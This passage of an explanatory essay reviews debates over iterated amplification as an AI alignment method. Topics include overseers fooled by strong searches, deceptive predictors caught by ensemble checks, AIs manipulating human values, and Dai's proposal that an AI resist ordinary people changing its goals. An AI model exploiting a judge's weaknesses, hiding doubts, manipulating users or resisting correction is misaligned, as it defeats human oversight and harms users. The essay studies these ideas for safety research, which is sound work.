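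Good estimates at every fork would save far more work. If A[1] always picked the correct branch, a search of length 20 would need only 40 estimates, two at each fork. If it picked correctly 95% of the time at each fork, it would go straight to the solution in only 36% of searches and would have to backtrack in the rest.

The commenter then asked about a more general shortcut. A[1] might have learned an algorithm G that takes *t* and produces a short list of likely strings to check, and questions about one branch at a time may recover little of G's benefit. The reply was that amplification needs only enough transferable knowledge to keep deepening its searches, just as AlphaGo's original network did not have to learn every rule of thumb that human experts used. The underlying model might also learn to apply G directly to longer strings, though the simple reinforcement learners of 2018 were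 poor at this kind of generalisation.

The reply conceded that at some levels of ability, an unaligned AI might be able to solve a problem that an aligned one could not. This gap would not matter if developers could build models beyond that range. The participants had no example of a problem that people can solve but that defeats the scheme because its shortcuts do not carry over to larger cases. Recovering the input to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is extremely hard to reverse, would defeat the scheme, but people cannot do that either.

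The exchange weakens the claim that H must understand insight to produce it. It does not show that the method would be efficient on real problems, where someone has to judge a half-finished idea without a test like F.

### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

Without such a test, an overseer must judge the search's results, and more searching creates more chances to find answers that fool the overseer. A participant in the prize thread argued that human creativity is safer because people search a limited number of possibilities, guided by habits of thought that usually lead them to harmless ones. They tend to find an acceptable solution or give up. An exhaustive search has neither protection, so it may reach a harmful solution that the overseer mistakenly approves.

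Saunders, writing as William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, showed that imitation does not avoid this problem. Let M₁ be the current model, and let M₂ be many copies of it working together. Given a question Y, M₂ can rate a possible answer X by asking, "How good is answer X to Y?" Saunders compared two ways to train M₁:

- With imitation, the amplified system samples many answers, keeps the one that M₂ rates highest, and trains M₁ to produce it.
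- With reinforcement learning, M₁ produces an answer, and training makes that answer more likely in proportion to M₂'s rating.

With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both methods converge on the answer that M₂ rates highest. Rohin Shah thought that even the imitation method was a form of reinforcement learning. Christiano confirmed that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step.

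Another answer to the insight objection is that the system can treat "What is the most useful thing to find out about this action?" as a question whose answers it rates and improves. It could then learn better ways to divide a problem than its trainers know, without anyone describing how it found them. Saunders warned that a long series of such improvements might make the system behave very differently from its trainers.

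Dai asked what would happen if M₂ had weaknesses. Training that ran long enough would produce a bad answer that M₂ rated highly, and would then make that answer more common. If one answer in a million is bad but gets a high rating from M₂, a search that samples 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a search that samples ten million is almost certain to. Dai suggested quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the highest-rated fraction of answers instead of always taking the top-rated one. This would make a rare bad answer less likely to be chosen, but would give up some of the benefit of searching.

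Saunders agreed that the problem affected both methods. He hoped that M₂ could either examine answers more carefully as the number of samples grew or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He described both hopes as still in "IOU status". Either approach would make an aligned system need more computation than an unaligned one that searches freely.

### How much extra cost is acceptable

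Christiano wanted aligned AI to perform nearly as well as unaligned AI because he expected developers to abandon a safe method that fell far behind. Only the distilled AI has to be fast, and in principle it can run as fast as an unaligned AI built with the same learning algorithm.

Saunders had asked how much overhead, including extra training time and human labour, would doom the plan. If an unaligned AI costs C and its aligned equivalent costs C + g(C), Christiano wanted g(C)/C to fall towards zero as AI systems became more complex, which is a demanding standard. The table illustrates his answers with three invented cost formulas.

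| Extra cost, g(C) | At C = 10,000 | At C = 100 million | At C = 1 trillion | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100√C | 100% | 1% | 0.01% | His goal |
| 10C | 1,000% | 1,000% | 1,000% | Pessimistic, but not doomed |
| C√C / 100 | 100% | 10,000% | 1,000,000% | Doom |

An argument that the overhead would stay at ten times the cost of the unaligned AI would have qualified for the prize. Even an overhead that stayed equal to the unaligned AI's cost would have made Christiano more pessimistic. His standard allows safety measures to be expensive at first if they later become a negligible part of the total cost. Paying H to design a good set of training questions might meet the standard if the same set could be used for ever larger models. Having several copies check every step would not, because the cost of checking grows with the cost of the model.

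Another participant in the prize thread thought that amplification would be slow at making discoveries because it divides knowledge among isolated agents. Discoveries benefit from a shared store of ideas, but in a hierarchy of such agents, a new insight has to pass through many intermediaries or wait for the next round of training. The participant expected the result to be at best a "speed superintelligence", which does ordinary work very fast, and to lose to a system with better ideas. The reply defended isolation as a way to keep questions familiar and protect agents from harmful inputs, which are reasons to accept slower discovery but do not make it faster.

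In the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one person tried to estimate how much longer it would take OpenAI to build a generally capable AI with safe distillation than to build one as fast as possible, if it had a budget of $10 million a year. The commenter gave a 3% chance that the aligned AI would take at most 1.1 times as long, 5% for at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times and 60% for at most 100 times, leaving a 40% chance that it would take even longer. The figures assume that distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever is needed to make it safe, which the commenter said was probably narrower than Christiano's plan.

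The commenter based the estimate on the idea that a developer free to use any model and any search method will probably do better than one restricted to methods that people can trust. This is a good reason to expect some disadvantage from the restriction, but it does not show how large the disadvantage will be, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way. The commenter still considered amplification perhaps the most promising approach, but thought that governments would also have to act. The commenter was very uncertain what they should do, but thought it might include restricting who could buy large amounts of computing power. Another participant worried that conclusive evidence that governments needed to act might arrive too late, because if safe methods made little progress, optimists could always blame the method or the researchers.

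### The charge of cheating

Christiano wanted his AI to match unaligned AI built with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods learn which actions earn reward without predicting what those actions will cause, while AlphaZero-style methods also use a model to plan ahead. He considered these the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term and particularly hard to align. He hoped that researchers would eventually find a safe equivalent of every powerful technique, but he did not mind if amplification failed at a task that these kinds of reinforcement learner could not solve either.

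The commenter who had raised the insight objection asked whether Christiano's comparison was "cheating", since it let an amplified AI that had lost its knowledge of French consult a human translator but did not let its rival learn from translators. A real competitor could use larger pieces of human work, or run amplification itself without splitting tasks so finely. The commenter concluded that amplification could either be aligned or match the best AI, depending on how finely it divided tasks, but not both.

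Christiano replied that learning from people raises a separate problem, because the people may be a harmful influence. He compared it to building an AI from a design found in an alien message. Developers would have to deal with that danger even if they had solved alignment for reinforcement learning. He granted that his definition of alignment covered such cases and that he should state his goal more carefully, but he did not think the problem particularly important.

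The commenter also doubted that anyone could separate a learning algorithm from what it produces. A strong reinforcement learner might learn to run any computation, including any other kind of AI, so matching it could mean matching all of those too. Christiano answered that he wanted a safe version of the optimisation the algorithm performs, not of everything the trained agent might later decide to do. He considered a problem outside his task if it would also arise with a trustworthy human in the AI's place. One example was an aligned AI making mistakes in building its successor.

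Christiano's restriction is reasonable for choosing a research problem, since nobody can match every possible AI at once. But it is a poor guide to whether the resulting system will survive competition, because developers can buy or build whichever system works best. Later progress has made the charge of cheating more serious. The strongest systems now learn first by imitating enormous amounts of human writing, which Christiano had set aside as a different kind of problem, and then build on that with reinforcement learning, the technique he was trying to match.

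### What reasoning models suggest about insight

Language models have made the first premise of the insight objection look much stronger, at least where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts mathematical problems or programming tasks, and training raises the probability of attempts that pass the check, without anyone having to explain how mathematicians get their ideas. By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for years, including Erdős problem 1196, posed in 1966, which concerns sets of large whole numbers in which no number divides another.

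Researchers disagree about how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already in the model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. Trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models did better when *k* was large. Suppose the original model has a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt, while the trained model always solves 80% of problems and never solves the rest. The trained model then leads by 80% to 1% with one attempt, but trails by 80% to 92% with 256.

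On this evidence, training helps a model find solutions that it could already reach but rarely did. That would be a problem for amplification, which needs each round to extend what the next can do. But making each step more reliable can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If a proof needs 12 correct steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 4,000 attempts. At 95% accuracy per step, it succeeds 54% of the time. Those proofs could then serve as steps in longer ones.

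Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, arguing that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. This matters for the comparison because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Setlur and Kumar, at Carnegie Mellon University, describe how training can do more than make existing solutions more likely. Many models are better at checking an answer than at producing one, so a model that proposes an answer, checks it and tries again is more likely to succeed if it repeats the cycle more often. Training rewards these longer attempts, and the resulting chains of reasoning can be much longer than the original model would normally write.

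This process supports part of Christiano's reply. A model can spend a long time searching, learn from the successful attempts, and begin its next search from a better position. The process also supports the commenter's claim that reinforcement learning can produce search habits that nobody knows how to describe.

But the reward comes from a reliable check of the answer, like the final score in Go. Nobody designed the steps to keep harmful optimisation out, and H did not divide the problems into questions that people could inspect. A correct proof shows that the search succeeded, but not what the model would do if a wrong answer could fool its judge. To test Christiano's cost standard, researchers would have to train the same starting model once by free reinforcement learning and once by aligned decomposition, then measure how the difference in cost changes as the models grow.

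## Whether humans reason well enough to be amplified

Even if every copy stayed faithful, no attack succeeded and the system kept pace with its rivals, it would reach only the conclusions that H would reach with a great deal of time and help. Christiano expected people given that time and help to reach good enough answers eventually. Alex Zhu, who also wrote the Christiano-endorsed FAQ on the plan, doubted that more than a very few people alive would.

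### One person multiplied by 10¹⁵

In 2018, Zhu asked LessWrong readers to imagine a button that makes one person, chosen by whoever pushes it, 10¹⁵ times more powerful through some mixture of faster thinking, greater intelligence and more resources. That person could then easily overpower the rest of the world. Zhu asked whether they would avoid an irreversible catastrophe.

In theory, about 50 rounds of amplification could produce a system equivalent to 10¹⁵ people. If H consults two copies in each round and the copying is perfect, the equivalent number of people roughly doubles each round, and 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

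Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 of the world's roughly 7.6 billion people would have a better than even chance of avoiding catastrophe. He held this view weakly and would not have been surprised to lower the number to ten or zero. Some failures are easy to predict. For example, an angry teenager with that much power might kill everyone. Zhu was more interested in people who mean well, and he saw two ways they could fail.

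One is to fall into what he called an epistemic pit, a badly wrong conclusion that takes a very long time, or forever, to escape. He thought that if any religious leader received this power, the whole world would probably stay religious forever. Humanity had not obviously fallen into a permanent pit so far, perhaps because no single ideology had dominated the world. Someone with decisive power has much less reason to take other people's views seriously.

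The other is to do something irreversible before understanding it. Zhu's examples were genocide, reorganising society so that it could never leave a pit, and building a superintelligence without appreciating the risks.

He attributed both failures to a lack of metaphilosophical competence, the ability to tell good from bad ways of settling philosophical questions, including questions about one's own values. He also used the term to cover rationality and ordinary philosophical skill, because he suspected that anyone with enough of one would acquire the others. A commenter objected that someone might discover a good method for doing philosophy but be unable to carry it out, or work out what rational behaviour is but have no motivation to behave that way.

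The empowered person could take the obvious precaution of doing nothing at first except learning to reason better. Zhu would have felt good about the outcome if he could be confident that the person would do this. But it might take far longer than a few seconds, and meanwhile somebody might threaten a nuclear attack or release an engineered virus. The person would then have to make irreversible decisions with the judgement they already had, and might turn to a more powerful AI as the only way out.

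Other participants gave very different estimates. One put the number at zero because they thought solitude would drive anyone mad. The same participant expected about 90% of adults to be good at achieving their goals if their sanity were guaranteed and they became more intelligent, not merely faster, but said those goals might include permanent authoritarian rule. Another thought the answer depended on details, such as whether the person first heard a five-minute lecture on the danger of fixing the world's values too early. Zhu replied that people had already tried five-minute lectures on the dangers of superintelligence.

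The developers would control many of these details. H would not be alone or rule anything, and might work for only a day at a time after careful briefing. The thought experiment is therefore a poor model of H's working conditions, but a better test of the assumption that more thinking leads people to better answers. If H has a false belief that no amount of reflection would remove, every copy will share it.

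### Whether better reasoning improves values

A commenter objected that Zhu had mixed two worries. Amplification might correct someone's poor reasoning, but it seemed unlikely to cure selfishness.

Zhu thought that people's values could not be separated from how they make decisions, because the first often come from the second. He described a man who is selfish because he believes that everyone else is. His behaviour makes other people treat him coldly, which confirms the belief. If he understood this, he might try being generous, find that people responded in kind, and stop being selfish.

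The commenter replied that this depends on how the agent works. An AI that wants only to make paperclips can become a much better planner and still want only paperclips. Its beliefs could be perfectly accurate, even though people might say it was stuck. The commenter concluded that intuitions about amplifying people may reveal little about amplifying AIs.

Zhu's example is plausible, at least for humans, but it supports optimism as much as pessimism. If better reasoning can cure selfishness, some people who are dangerous at first might improve as their abilities grow. Zhu did expect amplification to improve people's decisions substantially, though in most cases not enough. A man who believes his values can never change may not think of trying generosity, however intelligent he becomes.

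### The option of leaving the world alone

Christiano asked Zhu to compare an empowered person with the world as it was. His reply amounts to a short argument:

1. More than 1% of people, given this power, would let the world's deliberation continue on its present course.
2. The result would be at least as good as the present course. It would often be better, because many of these people would also take easy precautions such as preventing nuclear war.
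3. So if the present course is acceptable, more than 1% of people are safe to amplify.

One per cent of the world's 7.6 billion people is 76 million, which is 760,000 times Zhu's upper guess of 100. Christiano could understand the view that many people would do badly because they rushed, but not why anyone would think that 99.99999% would fail most of the time.

Christiano also asked what was supposed to make the present course work, and suggested three possibilities. Perhaps few people can make philosophical progress but many can recognise it, so it helps to have a wide variety of people producing ideas. Perhaps people cannot recognise it either, but better views win out in competition. Or perhaps progress depends on new generations, who start with fewer fixed opinions. For each theory, he expected more than 10% of people to agree with it and use their power to act on it, for instance by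 creating many new thinkers or handing control to the next generation.

He added that trust in the status quo is itself a strong philosophical position, and that he did not see why Zhu would be confident in that position but in no other. If ordinary deliberation reliably finds the truth, an empowered person does not need unusual wisdom, only a healthy respect for business as usual.

Zhu was himself pessimistic about the status quo, and thought that empowering the hundredth-best person would probably be an improvement. But he expected empowering the thousandth-best person to end in catastrophe. He favored waiting because more philosophical progress would give whoever was eventually amplified a better starting point. Christiano asked why ordinary researchers could solve problems that a superintelligent person could not. Zhu answered that he would not trust anyone to make enough progress unless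 they started from a strong enough base.

Zhu and Christiano disagreed partly because they used different standards. Zhu asked whether a person would probably avoid catastrophe, while Christiano asked whether that person would do worse than everyone else was already doing. If the world is more likely than not to ruin itself, someone who changes nothing fails Zhu's test, but that is no reason to prefer the world without them. Christiano's argument is strong as a comparison, and Zhu never explained why so few people would choose to leave things alone.

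The weak point is the first step, which is a guess about what people would do after an enormous change. Someone who sincerely promises to hand power back may think differently once they have it. It is also unclear how the world's deliberation could stay on its present course once everybody knew that one person could overrule it. Refusing to stop a war would also be a decision, and people would spend much of their effort trying to influence whoever held that power.

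Another participant thought the real difficulty was choosing whom to amplify. If 1% of people are safe, a random choice will be unsafe 99% of the time, and a better choice requires someone who can already recognise philosophical competence. The participant also saw an advantage in the ordinary way of making progress, because it has worked before, though slowly and with reversals, whereas nobody has tried amplifying one person.

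Yudkowsky, the plan's harshest critic, was less worried about this part of it. He thought moral reasoning at Christiano's level was plausibly enough for an acceptable outcome, and he preferred to spend research effort elsewhere. His view is compatible with Zhu's estimate, because Yudkowsky named only Christiano and Carl Shulman as reasonably aligned, and both could be among Zhu's hundred.

In a separate thread, Zhu argued that an AI could be corrigible and still lead its users to a terrible outcome. He imagined followers who blissfully trust a well-meaning messiah and never do anything about animal suffering. A commenter replied that corrigibility at least shifts the need for philosophical competence from the AI to the people who instruct it, whose power grows by some factor that may be far smaller than 10¹⁵. The commenter suggested using such an AI first to stabilise the world, so that people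 had time to think before making larger decisions. Zhu agreed with all of this. The plan would require less wisdom at the start, but somebody would still have to decide when people had thought enough.

### Telling a mistake from a difference in values

A commenter pointed out that it would be hard to know whether humanity had fallen into an epistemic pit, because a true conclusion may also last forever and feels the same to the person who holds it. Zhu answered that this was why people needed sound metaphilosophical principles. He believed that humanity was already in many pits, and suggested that Buddhist enlightenment might contain knowledge that nearly everyone had missed.

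The commenter offered slavery as an example of an epistemic pit. Someone who travelled back to 1600 and argued against it would have seemed mistaken to most of the people they met. Another participant objected that slavery was a moral error instead, because its supporters had different values, not false beliefs. A third thought that values and beliefs could be cleanly separated only in a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power. In humans, this participant argued, learning to notice what an enslaved person feels partly means learning facts, and it can change the learner's view of what is right.

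A participant tried to find a test for philosophical mistakes. Suppose a teenager wants to kill everyone. There are at least three ways to look for an error:

- Check the facts. If he wants to kill everyone only because he thinks the moon is made of green cheese, somebody can show him that it is not. Most values do not depend on a single fact like this.
- See whether an argument changes his mind. But a skilled persuader can talk people into all sorts of things, so this may reveal more about the persuader.
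- Ask whether he would regret it later. A person who rewires their own brain to care only about paperclips will never regret the decision, because it led to more paperclips.

The participant concluded that nobody understands the idea of a philosophical mistake well enough to say when someone is making one. This weakens Zhu's estimate of how many people would avoid pits, because the estimate requires knowing which conclusions are pits. For example, a believer could make much the same argument about Zhu that he made about religious people. He argued that they implicitly value logical consistency and so would become atheists if they reflected properly, though he would not trust them to get there.

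It also weakens Christiano's expectation that amplified people would end up with better versions of their ideas, since "better" also needs a standard. His 1% argument is less vulnerable because it uses the world's present course as its benchmark and needs no theory of which beliefs are correct.

### Wei Dai's human safety problems

Zhu asked which people could be trusted, while Wei Dai asked what happens to anyone's judgement in unfamiliar conditions. LessWrong's tag page *Human-AI Safety* lists two of Wei Dai's posts on the subject, from 13 and 16 December 2018.

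A human safety problem is a way human judgement fails when people face unfamiliar situations, great power or manipulation. Dai argued that machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training examples, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a person as "a really badly designed AI", full of security holes and safe only in that it has passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

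Dai had once thought of people as having the equivalent of software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. He came to think that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it. If that is right, it undermines the first step of Christiano's induction, which is that A[0] is aligned because it imitates H. Dai objected to any argument that assumes humans are safe and then tries to prove that a team of humans and increasingly powerful AIs is safe as well.

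He gave several examples of how an AI that sincerely wants to help could damage its users' values:

- It could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt.
- It could create pleasures that some part of the human mind cannot resist, like a much stronger version of social media addiction.
- While trying to find out what people most want, it could in effect search for situations in which their values give senseless answers.
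- At a user's request, it could produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely convincing.

Other damage would be deliberate. Dai expected a world with many AIs, whose owners would gain by changing other people's values. An attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the new values. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People could cut themselves off from outside contact, but then they would stop learning from one another. Someone with simple, fixed values would lose little by doing this, which gives the least thoughtful people an advantage.

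One commenter thought that gut feeling already provided protection. A grand theory of society may conclude that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, but people instinctively reject that conclusion. Dai replied with the example of a computer game in which lifelike creatures evolve by accident and appear to be conscious. Dai asked whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player first saves its state but never intends to restart it, or if identical copies are running elsewhere. Instinct developed in a world without such questions. Always leaving the game running is not safe either, because it may waste resources that could do more good. Dai later suggested using intuition and explicit reasoning to check each other.

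Another commenter thought explicit reasoning was more robust than Dai allowed, since it has worked well in conditions very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepted that people with enough time and friendly critics might converge on correct judgements. But they can be wrong for a long time first, and the two checks can fail together, as they do when people reason their way to what they already want to believe.

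Dai proposed giving an AI a final goal that refers to idealised people, for example simulated humans who live in a safe, supportive environment and never face anything before they are ready for it. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from ordinary people in the meantime. If those people became corrupted, a sufficiently capable AI could stop relying on them and work out the idealised people's judgement directly.

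Dai wanted the AI to resist any attempt by ordinary people to change its final goal, because it could not be sure that they were still uncorrupted. This conflicts with corrigibility, since an AI that wrongly concluded that its developers were corrupted would also resist them, and they could no longer correct the mistake. Christiano thought that IDA could instead produce an AI that was corrigible to some idealised human, though such an AI would still have to know what that human would say.

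### The overseer and the user

In the thread under Dai's first post, a respondent, evidently Christiano, pointed out that people have two roles in IDA. H trains the system to reason corrigibly, and a user later asks the finished AI for help. These may be different people, such as an engineer at Google and a visitor to its website.

The failures of H, the human supervisor, are part of the alignment problem. Developers have to train H to reduce these failures, but most will never go away, so they must also use H in a way that tolerates those that remain. Users' failures are a separate problem, because nobody can replace users with carefully trained supervisors. For these, Christiano suggested studying what corrupts people's values, building AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and changing laws and product defaults. He also mentioned giving wise people more influence.

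Dai had understood the argument for a basin of attraction as involving only one person, who trained the AI and whose preferences it learned. He asked whether the argument still held if these were two different people. Christiano explained that H trains a system to answer questions corrigibly, and that the system is then asked what an agent should do for a particular customer. Dai noted that a company's AI would also have to follow company policy, for instance by refusing to explain how to hack into a bank, which would limit its corrigibility to the customer. Christiano accepted that the engineers' imperfect motives would carry over into the product.

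### Christiano's test of scope

Christiano drew the boundary of alignment with the same test that he used in the argument about competition, which left out any problem that a trustworthy human in the AI's place would also face. In one exchange he listed mistakes that a well-meaning AI might make under pressure:

- Competition pushes it into a binding agreement that people later regret.
- It does not understand consciousness, so it runs simulations that turn out to involve terrible suffering.
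- Someone credibly threatens to blow up the world, and it gives in when it should have refused.
- It defends its users' values in a way that carries an unacceptable risk of extinction.

Christiano would not have called any of these an alignment problem. People would face them whether or not they built an AI, and solving them would probably require different techniques. A famous question in mathematics is not part of alignment just because an AI may one day settle it. He allowed that if an AI took control away from people and could then never resolve such problems, it would probably have failed at alignment.

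Zhu had classed every item on the list as an alignment failure, and he expected an AI that was trying to do the right thing to make some such mistake by default. Christiano thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was very clever in some ways and implausibly stupid in others, since to avoid the mistake it would only have to notice that a decision was momentous and consult its user. Dai answered that uneven ability was quite possible. Splitting questions into small pieces might work much better for engineering than for ethics, and the finished AI would be weak in any area where either amplification or distillation failed.

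Dai preferred a wider boundary that included problems that AI makes much worse and problems that AI design could help solve. The comments under *The argument from philosophical difficulty* show the difference. According to a draft summary there, the issue "seems like a question about humans rather than about AI", although almost no one is working on it. The reply was that relying on corrigible AIs to let people solve philosophy also requires a way to stop AIs from corrupting people's values, which is at least as much a question about AI.

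Christiano's test helps divide up research because it separates an AI's motives from the difficulty of knowing what is right. But assigning a problem to another field does not make it less dangerous. An AI could give millions of people a persuasive but mistaken moral argument in a week, while a wise adviser who made the same mistake would take longer to reach as many.

Christiano told Dai, under *The limits of corrigibility*, that he aimed to leave people at no disadvantage "relative to normal reflection". Dai feared that small errors in an AI's understanding of how its user wanted to change could grow into large ones. Many users also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the outcome. Dai wanted an AI at least as good at moral philosophy as it was at technology and persuasion, not one that never made moral errors.

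Christiano agreed that these problems were real and worth listing explicitly. He saw them as part of a more general problem: AI may be better at tasks with rapid feedback, such as engineering, than at tasks without it, such as philosophy. He thought amplification might help, since it is a way to do work that nobody can quickly check.

### How many people should work on it

Christiano and Dai also disagreed about the size of the danger. Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI would be clearly superhuman within 20 subjective years. In that case, he expected misalignment to destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. A third of 20% is about 6.7%, or roughly 0.3% a year over the 20 years. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about ten times less cost-effective.

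Dai thought that a well-motivated AI that corrupted human values was about as great a threat as a badly motivated one, and he put the chance of each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time. He added that about 20 researchers were working mainly on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, none were working mainly on value corruption. He argued that even Christiano's figures justified at least two. Christiano was happy with about ten researchers on motivation for every one on value corruption, so they disagreed less in practice than in philosophy.

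Christiano believed that careful people with an aligned AI could already protect their values fairly well. At the extreme, someone could reflect in isolation for as long as they needed while the AI looked after their resources, then take control when ready. He thought the greater obstacle was that most people do not care how their values change. Dai could not see how that was compatible with such a small estimated loss.

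Dai also objected to Christiano's description of the problem, in which society's values change and people have preferences about how they change. Mathematicians would not describe their subject that way, because they want their beliefs to be true. If there are true answers about what people should value, a society could change exactly as it preferred and still lose almost everything of worth. Nobody had shown whether such answers exist, so Dai thought Christiano's description made the problem look easier and less serious than it might be.

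### Whether an aligned AI can be a good philosopher

Five years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai asked why virtually nobody else was working to make AIs philosophically competent, and described the positions of four people he knew. One expected the first advanced AI to gain a large lead and quickly make it possible to run human minds on computers, and those minds could then settle the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea but was too busy to write it up. A third kept the subject at the back of their mind, and the fourth considered it important and neglected but was better suited to aligning AIs' intentions.

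One commenter doubted that there was a real problem to solve, suggesting that there might be no correct way of doing philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences, and that people simply reason as their upbringing has taught them. The commenter also thought that long abstract arguments without regular contact with reality usually lead people astray, and that preventing extinction was more urgent. Dai considered the possibility that there is no correct way of doing philosophy worth studying. Another participant argued that it would make the work more important, because people could not rely on a cleverer AI to find a right answer if none exists. They would have to choose how they want such questions settled before delegating them.

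In December 2025, Dai argued that training an AI to be aligned might itself make it a worse philosopher. He had hoped for AIs that were both aligned and highly competent at philosophy, and this argument reduced his hope. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody has solved metaethics, the question of what values are and whether any are objectively correct.
2. A competent philosopher should therefore be uncertain about it.
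3. On some plausible views, serving human wishes is not always right. If objective moral truths exist, for example, an AI should presumably follow them even where people disagree.
4. An AI that takes those views seriously cannot be completely sure that it should stay aligned with humans.
5. Training that rewards complete commitment to humans may therefore suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning.

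Dai thought that such training might teach the AI that there are no moral truths, because that belief fits best with unquestioning service. It might also teach the AI to admit uncertainty in general but never about its own values, or to hide its doubts. He assumed that the AI's philosophical beliefs could affect its behaviour, which he considered true now and for the foreseeable future. He was unsure how much weight to give the argument.

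One respondent questioned whether a single system had to do everything. Some AIs could research philosophy without applying the results to themselves, others could plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others could follow instructions. This might remove much of the conflict, but people would still have to judge which of the research system's conclusions to accept, so Zhu's question about their competence would remain. An AI can also doubt whether obedience is always right and still obey, as many conscientious officials do, so the fifth step follows only if training punishes the doubt as well as the disobedience.

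Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives philosophy a more practical role. Much of it consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which resembles the problem of an AI handling inputs unlike its training data. For example, people have firm views about harming other people but are less sure whether they may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend their views, but they may still care a great deal that an AI extends them as they would. Carlsmith therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy, and accepts that different humans might want different versions.

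Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. A sufficiently advanced AI will probably be able to work out how people would extend their concepts, but making it inclined to do so is harder. This is close to Christiano's separation of knowledge from motives, except that Carlsmith counts the inclination to reason in a human way as a motive.

Carlsmith argues that people can build advanced AI before they solve philosophy, or even settle on a method for solving it, as long as they take the next few steps well. An AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty may still behave honestly in every case that matters, especially if it does not try to be as honest as possible. In the previous essay in the series, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he questioned the claim that AIs with partly alien motives would inevitably seek a future that humans consider worthless. An AI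 also needs no sophisticated philosophy to recognise that it should not kill people or escape its developers' control, and it can often ask about other matters. Carlsmith would first build AIs that are safe in this basic sense, then use them to study the questions that need a closer match with human thinking.

This supports Christiano's decision to put many of Dai's problems outside alignment, at least for a while. But Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. People cannot safely postpone that problem, because the AIs that help with the later research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. These AIs will need a concept of manipulation that closely matches the human one, and they will have to extend it in ways people would endorse, even to cases people cannot understand. Dai had said in 2018 that nobody knew how to determine what counts as manipulation.

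## How much human judgment data training would need

Even people wise enough to amplify have only so many working days, and every example of their judgement uses up some of that time. Several critics thought the plan needed too much human data, but that charge covers three separate requirements:

- **Imitation:** the examples an AI needs before it can do what H does.
- **Detection:** the checks against a real person needed to expose an AI that imitates H well but occasionally slips in something harmful.
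- **Coverage:** the share of all possible inputs that somebody has tested.

A few thousand examples might teach an AI to answer customer complaints. But they would probably not reveal a mistake the AI makes on one complaint in a million, and they would cover almost none of the complaints people could write.

### Why each person gets only a day

Yudkowsky described each simulated person as limited to one day. The limit exists because longer training examples take more human time to produce. In a year, a thousand people who each work 250 days can produce 250,000 day-long examples, but only about 12,000 month-long ones. The limit also restricts what an AI can learn, since a person can show only some abilities within a day.

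Amplification is supposed to make up for agents having only a day to think, but it can do so only if they can build on one another's progress. Yudkowsky doubted that they could in the case of Hessian-free optimisation. If human data were cheap, developers could train agents to imitate people who think for months, and much of his objection would disappear.

In his comment on *Prize for probable problems*, Luca Rade expected each new round to take many experts years of full-time work. He assumed for the sake of argument that experts would agree to this, and said he had not seen anyone discuss that assumption. He gave no figures, but if each round took two years, 20 rounds would take 40 years.

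In a 2017 sketch of his efficiency targets, Christiano said he would be happy if training consulted the human overseer once for every 10,000 times it ran the agent. A training run of ten billion actions would still require a million consultations, or 4,000 years of one person's work if each took a day.

### A million predictors

The largest estimates concern detection. When Yudkowsky asked how anyone could get faithful imitations from powerful AIs that nobody had reason to trust, Christiano suggested a large collection of them. As Yudkowsky recalled the scheme, it had four steps:

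1. Developers train a million predictors of human behaviour, varied enough that at least one has faithful prediction as its only goal.
2. They compare the predictions and look for large disagreements.
3. When they find one, they pause the system and observe what a real person does.
4. They discard the predictors that were wrong.

At least one predictor must be honest, but the developers don't need to know which. They do need enough human time to run a test at any moment, because a deceptive predictor may give good answers for a long time before it gives a bad one. Christiano agreed that running a million separate predictors would be far too slow. He hoped to use what he called an implicit ensemble, which would represent them implicitly within a system that needs much less computation.

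### Yudkowsky's fourteen million samples

Yudkowsky imagined a system of small agents that exchange a quadrillion messages, and an attacker who can corrupt the system's output by tampering with a billion of them, or one in every million. A dishonest predictor would therefore give its fake messages a total probability of 0.0001%, which it would have to take from the messages a person might really send.

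The person never sends a fake message, so no single check exposes the predictor. Each check only shows that the person sent something to which an honest predictor had given very slightly more probability. After *n* checks, the odds in favour of the dishonest predictor have shrunk by a factor of

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

A million checks therefore reduce its odds by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Seven million reduce them by a factor of about 1,100, enough to reach Yudkowsky's target of 1,000 to 1.

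With a million predictors competing, some will also gain a lead by luck. If a million people each guess ten coin flips, about a thousand will get all ten right, and each will look about 1,000 times better than someone who gave even odds on every flip. Dishonest predictors could gamble in the same way. Developers need about fourteen million checks to overcome a lucky lead of 1,000 to 1 and still reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against such a predictor.

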